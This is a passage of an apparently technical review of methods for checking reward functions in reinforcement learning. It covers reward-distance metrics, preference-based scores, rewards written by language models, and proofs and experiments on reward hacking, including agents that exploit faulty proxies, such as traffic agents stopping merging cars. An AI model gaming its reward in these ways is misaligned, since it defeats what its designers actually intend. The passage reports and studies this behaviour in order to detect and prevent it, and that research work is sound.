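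One variant of VAL removes potential shaping but doesn't average over next states, so it keeps rewards for impossible transitions. It did about as well as full VAL when the measure weighted each transition by its probability, which gives impossible transitions no weight. Some of STARC's advantage may therefore come from ignoring impossible transitions, and EPIC could get part of that advantage from a better coverage distribution.

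Skalse and colleagues also tried STARC in Reacher, where the states are continuous and a program can only estimate the distance. On their scale, 0 means two rewards are equivalent, 2 means they are opposite, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 | fairly small |
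| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Minus the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but two equivalent rewards were estimated to be 0.90 apart. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which they say inflates the estimates. That cannot fully explain the errors, because the estimate for the opposite reward is too small. Random errors in the two canonical rewards weaken any correlation between them, positive or negative, which moves every estimated distance towards 1.41.

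EPIC doesn't have this problem with shaping. Its program averages over the same sample of states for every transition, so the potentials cancel exactly apart from a constant, whichever states are in the sample. With VAL, a neural network learns the state values separately for each reward, and the errors of two networks don't cancel. A designer who measured a VAL distance of 0.90 between two rewards in Reacher could not tell whether they were equivalent or substantially different.

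### When most transitions are missing

EPIC needs the reward for moving from a given state to every state in its sample. This is easy to get if the reward function is a program that accepts any transition, but sometimes a designer has only a log of transitions and their rewards. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of states, and an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of the transitions between them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for such logs.

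Suppose the current state has a potential of 20, so shaping lowers the reward for every move out of it by 20. EPIC cancels this by subtracting the average reward over all moves out of the state. If there are eight such moves and the log contains only three, the program adds up three rewards but still divides by eight, so it cancels only 7.5 of the 20. In a simulation with eight states, a canonical value that should have been the same in every run had a standard deviation of 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

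SRRD averages only over next states that appear in the log. For a transition from s to s′, it uses six sets of states:

- S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ those that follow s (apart from states that end the episode).
- S₃ contains every state where a logged move starts, and S₄ every state where one ends.
- S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ those that follow S₂.

The canonical reward is the sum of the eight terms in the left column below, where A is a random action and each term after the first is an average. The right column lists what shaping with a potential Φ adds to each term.

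| Term | Effect of shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S₁) | γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S₂) | Φ(s) − γΦ(S₂) |
| −γR(S₃, A, S₄) | γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄) |
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ³Φ(S₅) − γ²Φ(S₁) |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | γΦ(S₂) − γ²Φ(S₆) |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γ²Φ(S₆) − γΦ(S₃) |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | γ²Φ(S₄) − γ³Φ(S₅) |

The first four terms resemble EPIC's. They cancel the potentials of s and s′ but leave those of S₁ to S₄. In EPIC, these also cancel because all four sets are the same. Here, the last four terms remove the remaining potentials, so the right column adds up to zero.

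This cancellation is exact only if the log contains every transition used in the terms. The last two terms are the most likely to use transitions missing from the log, because S₆ is not made up of states that follow S₃, and S₅ is not made up of states that follow S₄. But S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄, so the log will contain at least some of the transitions in these two terms.

The researchers tested SRRD on pairs of equivalent rewards, whose distance should be 0, in a 20-by-20 grid and a grid version of Bouncing Balls. They drew a separate log for each reward and varied the size of the logs. SRRD needed fewer transitions than DARD to approach 0, and DARD generally needed fewer than EPIC. When the agent could only move to neighbouring squares, the logs never covered more than 10% of all transitions, and EPIC did little better than comparing the rewards without canonicalisation.

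In a second test, a program had to identify which agent a reward came from by finding the most similar rewards among labelled examples. The researchers used seven domains, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was the most accurate method in 23 of the 28 combinations. With StarCraft's own game score as the reward, it identified 76.5% of agents correctly, compared with 69.5% for DARD, 67.4% for EPIC and 65.5% without canonicalisation. This is evidence that SRRD groups rewards by their source, but it provides little evidence about regret, because the program was scored on naming the right agent, regardless of how well that agent behaved.

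SRRD removes only potential shaping. When the researchers added increasing random noise to the rewards, all three methods got worse until they did no better than the uncorrected comparison. The researchers left STARC out of the tests because calculating state values takes too much computation. SRRD also takes a lot of computation, since the number of steps grows with the square of the size of the second batch of samples. With the batch sizes that Gleave and colleagues used, EPIC needs about a billion steps and SRRD about 35 trillion, so in practice SRRD has to use smaller batches.

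### Testing with a known true reward

Measuring an agent's regret requires the true reward, so researchers can only run these tests where they already have it. This also limits the errors they can study. The learned rewards in the EPIC and DARD experiments came from feedback and demonstrations that programs generated from the true reward. Their errors therefore arose in learning, not from a person forgetting to account for lava or misjudging how many infections a lockdown must prevent to be worthwhile.

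The results also provide no threshold for an acceptable distance. In Bouncing Balls, an EPIC distance of 0.690 came with no loss in the agents' performance, while in Reacher a distance of 0.165 came with a 60% loss. A designer can compare distances within one task and one coverage distribution, but a single distance, such as 0.2, means very little on its own.

Outside a benchmark, the designer has to measure distances from a stand-in for the true reward, and errors in the stand-in can shift those distances. In Reacher, the DARD distances of the good and bad learned rewards differed by only 0.014, so a stand-in 0.007 away from the true reward could hide the difference.

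Some uses of a reward distance don't require a true reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* suggests one such use for companies that regularly retrain a reward on new data. Before deploying a new version, engineers would measure its distance from the deployed one, which they have already tested at some expense. If the distance is large, they would look at the transitions where the two disagree and decide which version is right.

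## Comparing a reward with human preferences when the true reward is unknown

EPIC, DARD and STARC can reveal errors in a reward only by comparing it with one the designer already trusts, and outside benchmarks there is usually no such reward. The designer can still test a reward against people's preferences between outcomes. For example, a person may be certain that a parked car is better than a crashed one even if they couldn't write down the right reward for driving.

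### Yes-or-no tests

The simplest test of this kind compares the crash with the parked car. The same test works for any two trajectories that everyone concerned would rank the same way. Knox knows of no more powerful way to find errors in a reward.

The slides also apply this thinking to an agent that should cross a grid to a goal as fast as possible. A designer might give it 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. Without discounting, an agent that starts five steps away gets a return of 5 by walking straight there. If it first steps back, it then takes six steps towards the goal and gets a return of 6. The reward is wrong because it ranks this detour above the direct route, which anyone would prefer. A reward of −1 for every step ranks these two routes correctly, with a return of −5 for the direct route and −7 for the detour.

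If the reward's ranking of a pair clearly conflicts with the human preference, there is an error, but agreement rules out an error only for that pair. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* criticizes the tests that Knox and MacGlashan described in 2024 for giving only a yes-or-no answer. A designer who is improving a reward step by step, or choosing between two flawed ones, needs to know how much is wrong.

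### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The same paper proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which turns such tests into a score. A person ranks several trajectories, or compares some pairs of them, and a program ranks the same trajectories by return. The coefficient is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The score is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, and it too ranges from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs put in opposite orders, so a score of 0.8 means the person and the reward disagree on one pair in ten.

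Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A person also considers a lottery, a drive with a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Option | Expected return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% arrive, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
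| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four options make six pairs. The person's ranking and the reward's ranking match on five pairs and differ on whether the risky drive is better than staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) ≈ 0.67.

The reward scores a perfect 1 on the three certain outcomes, so the error appears only when the lottery is included. It would still score 1 on those outcomes if a crash returned −1 instead of −50, although the car would then earn more on average by setting off with a 90% chance of crashing than by staying parked (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1). A ranking of certain outcomes doesn't show how much worse one is than the next, which determines the risks an agent takes. A comparison that includes only one lottery can still miss errors. If a crash returned −100, the reward would agree with the person on all six pairs but still favour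 driving with a 5% chance of a crash.

Ties lower the score less than disagreements do. If a reward returns 10 for arriving and 0 for anything else, staying parked and crashing tie. Among the three certain outcomes, P is then 2 and X is 1, so the score is 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

### Why each pair needs the same start

Adding potential shaping should not change a useful score. But shaping lowers each return by the potential of the starting state, so it can reverse the order of trajectories that start in different states, as it did in the corridor. The coefficient is guaranteed to stay the same under shaping only if the two options in each comparison have the same starting state or, for lotteries, the same distribution of starting states.

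If two options have different start-state distributions, potential-based reward shaping can reverse how the reward ranks them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves this by placing a large enough potential on the states where the preferred option is more likely to start.

The researchers therefore fixed the agent's starting square in their experiments with the Hungry Thirsty game and put food and water in adjacent corners. Many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study worked in that layout but failed when the corners were far apart, so a score from one layout could miss such failures. However, the theorem only requires the two sides of each comparison to share a start, so a designer can include pairs from several layouts.

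### Choosing between two rewards

The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. Each made four choices given only the two rewards, four given each reward's coefficient as well, and four given the coefficients and a plot of the two rankings. A choice was correct if agents trained on that reward kept themselves fed for longer.

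Participants chose correctly 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with both the coefficient and the plot. Without the coefficient, six of the 11 participants did no better than chance. They found the task easier with the coefficient, rating their workload at 1.96 instead of 3.19 on a seven-point scale. They also took about half as long, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the measured time excludes the time an expert needs to produce a ranking.

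Most of the choices were between a reward that worked and one that failed almost completely. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward were fed for fewer than two steps out of 200, compared with 30 to 52 for the better one. The "expert" was a program that ranked trajectories by the true reward, which is how long the agent was fed. The study therefore shows that people can use an accurate score, but it does not show that rankings made by a human would produce an accurate score.

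The researchers tested how many trajectories a person has to rank by scoring 54 rewards on samples of different sizes and comparing the results with scores from 1,200 trajectories. With 12 trajectories, the two sets of scores had an average Kendall's tau of 0.83, meaning that about 91% of pairs of rewards were in the same order in both. With 25 trajectories, tau rose to 0.93. These samples deliberately mixed poor, middling and good behaviour, and the game is small, so harder tasks may need more trajectories.

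### Tuning the reward for a lunar lander

Choosing between finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated vehicle that has to land on a pad between two flags. The weights covered changes in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact; use of the main and side engines; crashes; and safe landings.

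This time, one of the researchers supplied the preferences by watching 148 pairs of video clips and picking the better landing in each. Participants reviewed 15 of the pairs. After each change of weights, all participants saw the new returns for both trajectories in every pair, and six also saw the coefficient. The other five could have worked it out by counting agreements, so the experiment tested the benefit of a summary rather than of extra information.

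Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each participant's final reward and ran 125 test landings per reward. The average success rate was 0.63 in the group that saw the coefficient and 0.20 in the group that didn't, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.20. The individual results, in order of the coefficient, show why the errors are so wide:

| Coefficient of final reward | Saw the coefficient | Success rate |
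|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0 |
| 0.41 | No | 0 |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.61 | No | 0 |
| 0.62 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 0.64 | No | 0.99 |
| 0.68 | No | 0 |
| 0.73 | Yes | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 0.76 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 0.81 | Yes | 0.99 |

The 0.20 comes entirely from one person. The reported p-value of 0.042 is from a one-sided test, which tests only for a benefit, and a two-sided test gives about 0.08. If one more person without the coefficient had succeeded about 99% of the time, the one-sided p-value would have been about 0.11. The result is encouraging, but 11 people are too few to show how large the benefit is.

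The coefficient detected gross mistakes. The three lowest scores all belong to rewards with a weight of the wrong sign. One gives 20 for crashing, and two reward the lander for moving away from the pad. In the middle of the table, the coefficient barely predicts landing success. Scores of 0.61 and 0.68 corresponded to no successful landings, while scores of 0.62 and 0.64 corresponded to almost all landings being successful.

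One reason is that many comparisons have little to do with success. When both clips showed failures, the researcher preferred a quick crash to one that wasted fuel by hovering first. That comparison counts as much as one between a success and a failure. Another reason is that a reward can rank clips well and still be hard to learn from. The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Its low success rate may be because an untrained agent rarely lands safely, though this reward also didn't specify where to land.

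### Training a reward on the coefficient

Participants who saw the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others. A program could adjust the weights instead, but the coefficient is hard to optimize directly because a small change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order. The coefficient therefore stays constant and then suddenly jumps.

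Muslimani and colleagues therefore propose Soft-TAC, a smooth approximation. For a pair in which the person prefers a trajectory with return G₁ to one with return G₂, it calculates

tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

and then averages the results over all pairs. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. When α is very large, each pair counts as almost exactly 1 or −1, so in the absence of ties the average approaches the coefficient.

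The usual way to learn a reward from preferences is to assume that the person chooses the first trajectory with probability 1 / (1 + e^(G₂ − G₁)) and to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which means minimizing a cross-entropy loss. This loss differs most from Soft-TAC on pairs that the reward gets badly wrong. If the preferred trajectory's return is 5 lower than the other's, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is 0.99, so the pair strongly affects training. The slope for Soft-TAC, with α at 1, is about 0.0002, so the pair has almost no effect. If the return is only 0.5 lower, the slopes are similar, at 0.62 for cross-entropy and 0.79 for Soft-TAC.

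Ignoring such pairs is useful if the person made a mistake, but harmful if the person was right and the reward is badly wrong. Muslimani and colleagues prove that random labelling errors don't affect which reward is best under Soft-TAC, as long as every label is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof assumes that some available reward fits all the correct labels, and it applies as α approaches infinity, whereas the experiments used an α of 1.

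The clearest gains came in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. A program learned a reward for fast driving by adjusting only the weight for progress along the track. New agents then trained on this reward and drove all 552 cars in the game.

| Reward | Weight for progress | Average best lap | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 seconds | 1.2 |
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 seconds | 5.0 |
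| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 seconds | 11.0 |

The reward had a single adjustable weight, so it could not fit every comparison. Under cross-entropy, the pairs it got wrong offset the others, and the weight stopped growing. But the 1,429 preferences came from lap times, not from people, and a designer could have tried a few values of the weight by hand.

For a second test, people ranked races from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. Agents trained on the aggressive Soft-TAC reward left the track and hit other cars more often than agents with the default reward, but they did not finish significantly higher. Agents trained on the timid reward had fewer collisions and finished lower.

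Elsewhere, the advantage was small or uncertain. In Lunar Lander, agents landed successfully 70% of the time when trained on Soft-TAC rewards, 50% on cross-entropy rewards, and 100% on the game's own reward. The difference between the two learned rewards could easily be due to chance. In Hopper, agents trained on either kind of learned reward earned about 1,000 points, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward.

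### Rewards written by language models

Designers increasingly use language models to write rewards, and these rewards also need checking. In LEARN-Opt (Cardenoso, 2025), language models use a description of the task to write both the reward and the measures of success. Nobody has to define success in advance, but if a model misunderstands the task, the reward and the measures may contain the same mistake.

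Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use language models differently in Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a two-stage method for tasks in which trying out policies is dangerous or expensive.

In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They list what people might care about, discard whatever they cannot measure with the available data, and write a short program for each remaining feature. For a pandemic, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The models also guess the possible range of each feature's total over an episode.

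The second stage sets the weights. A program generates trajectories by picking a random total for each feature within its range. It then asks for a preference between two trajectories that differ in at most two features, such as fewer critical cases under a long lockdown or more cases under a short one. To reduce the number of questions, it picks pairs that the rewards consistent with earlier answers rank differently. Suppose those answers imply that avoiding one critical case is worth between 2 and 10 days of lockdown. All the remaining rewards then rank one extra day of lockdown above one extra case, so asking about that trade would add no information. Asking about five extra days would rule out some of the rewards, because they rank that trade differently.

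The tests used the lockdown, insulin and traffic tasks from earlier work by Pan and colleagues, with two true rewards per task. The table compares EARS with rewards that Gemini 3 wrote directly from a detailed description of the true reward. In EARS, Gemini 3 used the same description to answer the questions. The scores are coefficients calculated over 500 real trajectories, using the true reward in place of a person.

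| Task and what the true reward covers | Model writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: infections, lockdowns, needless tightening | near 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic: infections and lockdowns | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: mainly health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: mainly cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: speed alone | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS helped most with insulin when health was the priority. It barely helped with speed and safe distances, where its standard error was as large as its score. For the first pandemic reward, the description included exact trade-offs, such as one more percentage point of the population in critical condition being as bad as the strictest lockdown. The model that wrote the reward directly still produced one with no clear relation to the true reward.

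In another test, the answers came from the true reward, with random errors. With 2,000 answers, EARS scored 0.73 on the first pandemic reward, compared with 0.32 using Gemini 3's answers. This suggests that the features were adequate and that Gemini 3's answers caused most of the drop in score. The 0.73 may be too high, though, because the researchers tested the result on the same 500 trajectories they had used to fit a substitute for the true reward. They needed a substitute because the true reward cannot score invented trajectories.

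The choice of features also affects the scores. When the program invented trajectories directly from the simulator's raw variables, the scores for the two insulin rewards fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. No person answered the questions in these tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge invented trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible.

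### The choice of trajectories and judges

Comparing real trajectories also takes people a lot of time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same three tasks, and its pandemic task requires 6,241 comparisons per round, each between two trajectories of 192 steps. At a minute per comparison, one round would take a person about 104 hours. The experiments used the true reward to simulate these preferences.

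People can also be inconsistent or wrong. The coefficient assumes that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. If the person prefers Z to X, a reward that ranks the three without ties can match at most two of the three preferences, so it scores at most 0.33. A low score may therefore reflect a problem with the answers. A high score only means that the reward agrees with whoever gave the answers, which in Lunar Lander was a single researcher.

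The coefficient also gives every disagreement the same weight, however serious it is. Suppose a person ranks 12 trajectories, and a reward puts the worst of them first but has the other 11 in the right order. Eleven of the 66 pairs are then wrong, and the coefficient is 0.67. It would be the same if the 11 wrong pairs were all between almost equally good trajectories. With 500 trajectories, putting the worst one first lowers the coefficient only to 0.99, yet an agent trained on this reward would aim for the worst trajectory.

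If nobody includes that trajectory, the score can be a perfect 1. The 500 trajectories in the EARS tests came from agents at various stages of training on the true reward, so those agents had no incentive to exploit loopholes in the learned one. A designer could add trajectories from an agent trained on the reward under test, which would be more likely to exploit its loopholes, but that requires the training run that the coefficient was meant to avoid.

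## When a small error in the reward leads to a large loss

A reward can pass a check on typical behaviour and still fail once an agent optimises it. Several proofs show how accurate a reward has to be for unrestricted optimisation to be safe, and in most of them it has to be perfect. Experiments suggest that large losses are common but not inevitable.

### When a proxy is completely safe

The strictest standard is that raising the proxy return should never lower the true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. The definition allows ties, so a reward that is the same everywhere is unhackable but useless for training.

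In the paper's main example, a robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no combination has a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which has twice the true reward.

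Both results assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, the proxy that omits the kitchen, which was safe before, becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under this proxy and has a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 earns only 0.5 under the proxy but has a true value of 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy either gives all policies the same return or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. (The exception is a true reward that is itself indifferent between all policies.)

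The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. If the rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose a third policy is worth as much under the true reward as a 60% chance of following the best policy and a 40% chance of following the worst, but is worth a 70% chance of the best under the proxy. A 65% chance of the best is then better than the third policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. The percentage must therefore be the same under both rewards for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies the same way.

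It doesn't help to consider only policies with a nearly optimal proxy return, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

Two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if their STARC distance is 0, so any informative proxy at a positive distance is hackable, however small the distance. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never cause harm, because their definition also counts policies that no agent would find. For example, a policy that solves climate change would have a low proxy return and a high true return, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find it.

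*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a milder definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy. Suppose the base policy cleans each room with a probability of one half, for a true return of 1.5. A robot that optimises the attic-only proxy may clean only the attic, for a true return of 1, so it is hacking. If it optimises the proxy that omits only the kitchen, it cleans at least two rooms, so it is not hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that the rewards its method repairs do not lead to reward hacking under this definition.

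### Low average error and high regret

A low average error does not guarantee a small loss either. Suppose a program learns the reward for the corridor of A, B and G from a log of someone's behaviour. The learned reward is correct except that it gives 2 instead of 0 for staying in A. The person rarely stayed in A, so this error affects one transition in 1,000, and the average error on the log is 0.002.

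An agent that starts in A and optimises this reward stays there forever. It earns 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 under the learned reward and 0 under the true one, so its regret is 9, the largest possible. If the move made up only one transition in a million, the average error would be 0.000002 and the regret would still be 9. The Mirage reward, whose EPIC distance was only 0.00005 under expert coverage, failed for the same reason.

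The agent makes the misjudged move 1,000 times as often as the person did. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses this effect for language models and separates two quantities. One, L, is the average squared error of the reward on its training data. The other, C, measures how far the trained policy departs from those data. If C is the average over the data of the squared ratio between the policy's frequency and the data's frequency, then

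average error on the policy's own behaviour ≤ √(C × L).

In the corridor, the ratio is 1,000 for one transition in 1,000 and 0 for the rest, so C is 1,000. L is 4 / 1,000 = 0.004. The bound is √(C × L) = √4 = 2, which equals the reward error at every step the agent takes.

A small average error is less dangerous if the data cover everything the agent could do. If every possible transition makes up at least a fraction p of the data and the average error is ε, the reward for any single transition is off by at most ε/p. The regret is then at most 2ε / (p(1 − γ)). If p is 0.001 and γ is 0.9, this bound guarantees a regret below 0.9 only if the average error is below 0.000045. In a task with a million possible transitions, p is at most one in a million, so the average error must be at least a thousand times smaller for the same guarantee.

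Keeping the agent's behavior close to the data also helps. If the agent may make each transition at most ten times as often as the person did, it can stay in A for at most 1% of its steps, so the error adds at most 0.02 to its average reward per step. Developers of language models often subtract a penalty that grows as the model's outputs diverge from the original model's. The penalty limits the error only if the reward's training data resemble the original model's outputs, and a strong one also limits how much the model can improve.

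### Why the true return rises and then falls

As an agent gradually gets better at earning a misspecified reward, its true return may rise before it falls, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation of a system that ranks posts. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimizing a proxy reward first raises the true return and then lowers it. They used small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random worlds, and blended pairs of random rewards to produce proxies at various distances from the true reward. The effect appeared in 19.3% of the experiments. Rewards written by people aren't random blends, so the figure for real tasks could be higher or lower.

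They explain the drop geometrically. As in the geometry behind STARC, each policy is a point in a solid shape with flat sides, and a reward is a direction. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms with a button in each. It presses the first button with probability x and the second with probability y, so its policies form a square. The true reward gives 1 for each press, while the proxy gives 2 for pressing the first button and −1 for pressing the second. Without discounting, the true return is x + y and the proxy return is 2x − y.

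| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with a coin toss in each room | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Agent always presses the first button | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The steepest way to raise the proxy return is to raise x twice as fast as y falls. This also raises the true return until x reaches 1, the edge of the square. After that, the agent can raise the proxy return only by lowering y, which reduces the true return.

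If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the shape, the true return always rises at first. Each new edge that the path reaches bends it further from the proxy's direction, so the true return is more likely to fall as training continues.

This leads to a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy. If the agent's path makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward is at most φ + θ. The true return can fall only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees. In terms of returns, the designer should stop as soon as

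gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × size of the proxy.

The distance is between the discounted counts that describe the policies, and the size leaves out parts of the proxy that don't affect how it ranks policies.

In the example, θ is about 72 degrees. The first stretch follows the proxy exactly, so φ is 0 and training is safe. Along the edge, φ is about 63 degrees, so θ + φ is about 135 degrees. The rule stops training when the true return is at its peak of 1.25.

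In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented every drop in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it must stop training when any reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small, but the guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, so designers can use a reward distance to decide how long to train.

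### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what someone does, so it needs a model of how people act on their goals. The model might assume that people act optimally, or that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a STARC distance to measure how far the inferred reward can be from the true one if this model is slightly wrong. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

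Models of imperfect choice include a "temperature" that sets how reliably people pick the better action. Assuming the wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can lead to a large loss. Suppose someone can walk straight to work, for a reward of 1, or go through a café, for a reward of 0 on both legs. They discount by 0.95 per step, but the program inferring their reward assumes 0.9. Under that assumption, a reward of −90 for entering the café and 100 for walking on from there gives the café route a return of −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0, the same as under the true reward, so the program cannot distinguish the two rewards. If it infers the wrong one, an agent trained on that reward with the person's actual discount factor would go through the café, because that route returns −90 + 0.95 × 100 = 5, compared with 1 for walking straight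 to work.

Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true reward, as long as the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes. They slightly overstate this by calling the two rewards nearly unrelated. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while unrelated rewards are at 90 degrees, or about 0.71 apart.

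The same holds for errors in the transition dynamics, even with rewards far less extreme than the earlier −999 for success. For example, suppose that on a slippery grid, someone who tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. If the program infers the second reward and an agent uses it on a grid that isn't slippery, the agent gets a reward of −1 for every move to the right.

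Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter as much. If a person's choices change smoothly with their reward, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for reaching a goal lead to almost identical behaviour, even though they are opposites. Ruling out small rewards doesn't solve this, because potential shaping can make the rewards arbitrarily large without changing behaviour.

These theorems are about the worst case, and a program that considers only simple rewards might never infer rewards of −90 and 100 for a trip to a café. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors but better models reduce them.

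### More capable agents and sudden drops

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports an early systematic experiment on how capability affects reward hacking. Pan et al. wrote nine faulty proxies for simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid, then trained neural networks of increasing size on each. Some proxies cover the right things in the wrong proportions (misweighting), some measure the wrong thing, such as speed instead of travel time (an ontological error), and some measure the right thing in too small an area (an error of scope).

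| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed instead of travel time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | Weight | No | No |
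| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The clearest sudden drop in performance was in a traffic task, where cars had to merge onto a busy highway and the proxy reward was average speed. Smaller neural networks slowed the highway traffic slightly to let the cars in. Larger ones stopped the merging cars completely. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway drove faster, but average travel time also rose because the stopped cars never got anywhere. Someone extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

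In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated over the agents' trajectories, even where reward hacking occurred. A designer who checked only the correlation would have approved these proxies.

The count of five harmful proxies out of nine depends on the choice of true reward. In the insulin task, the true reward was the cost of treatment for a patient with little money, so the larger networks counted as misaligned even though they reduced the patient's health risk. Network size was also only one measure of capability. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true reward under the misweighted proxy, but longer training eventually did.

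Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

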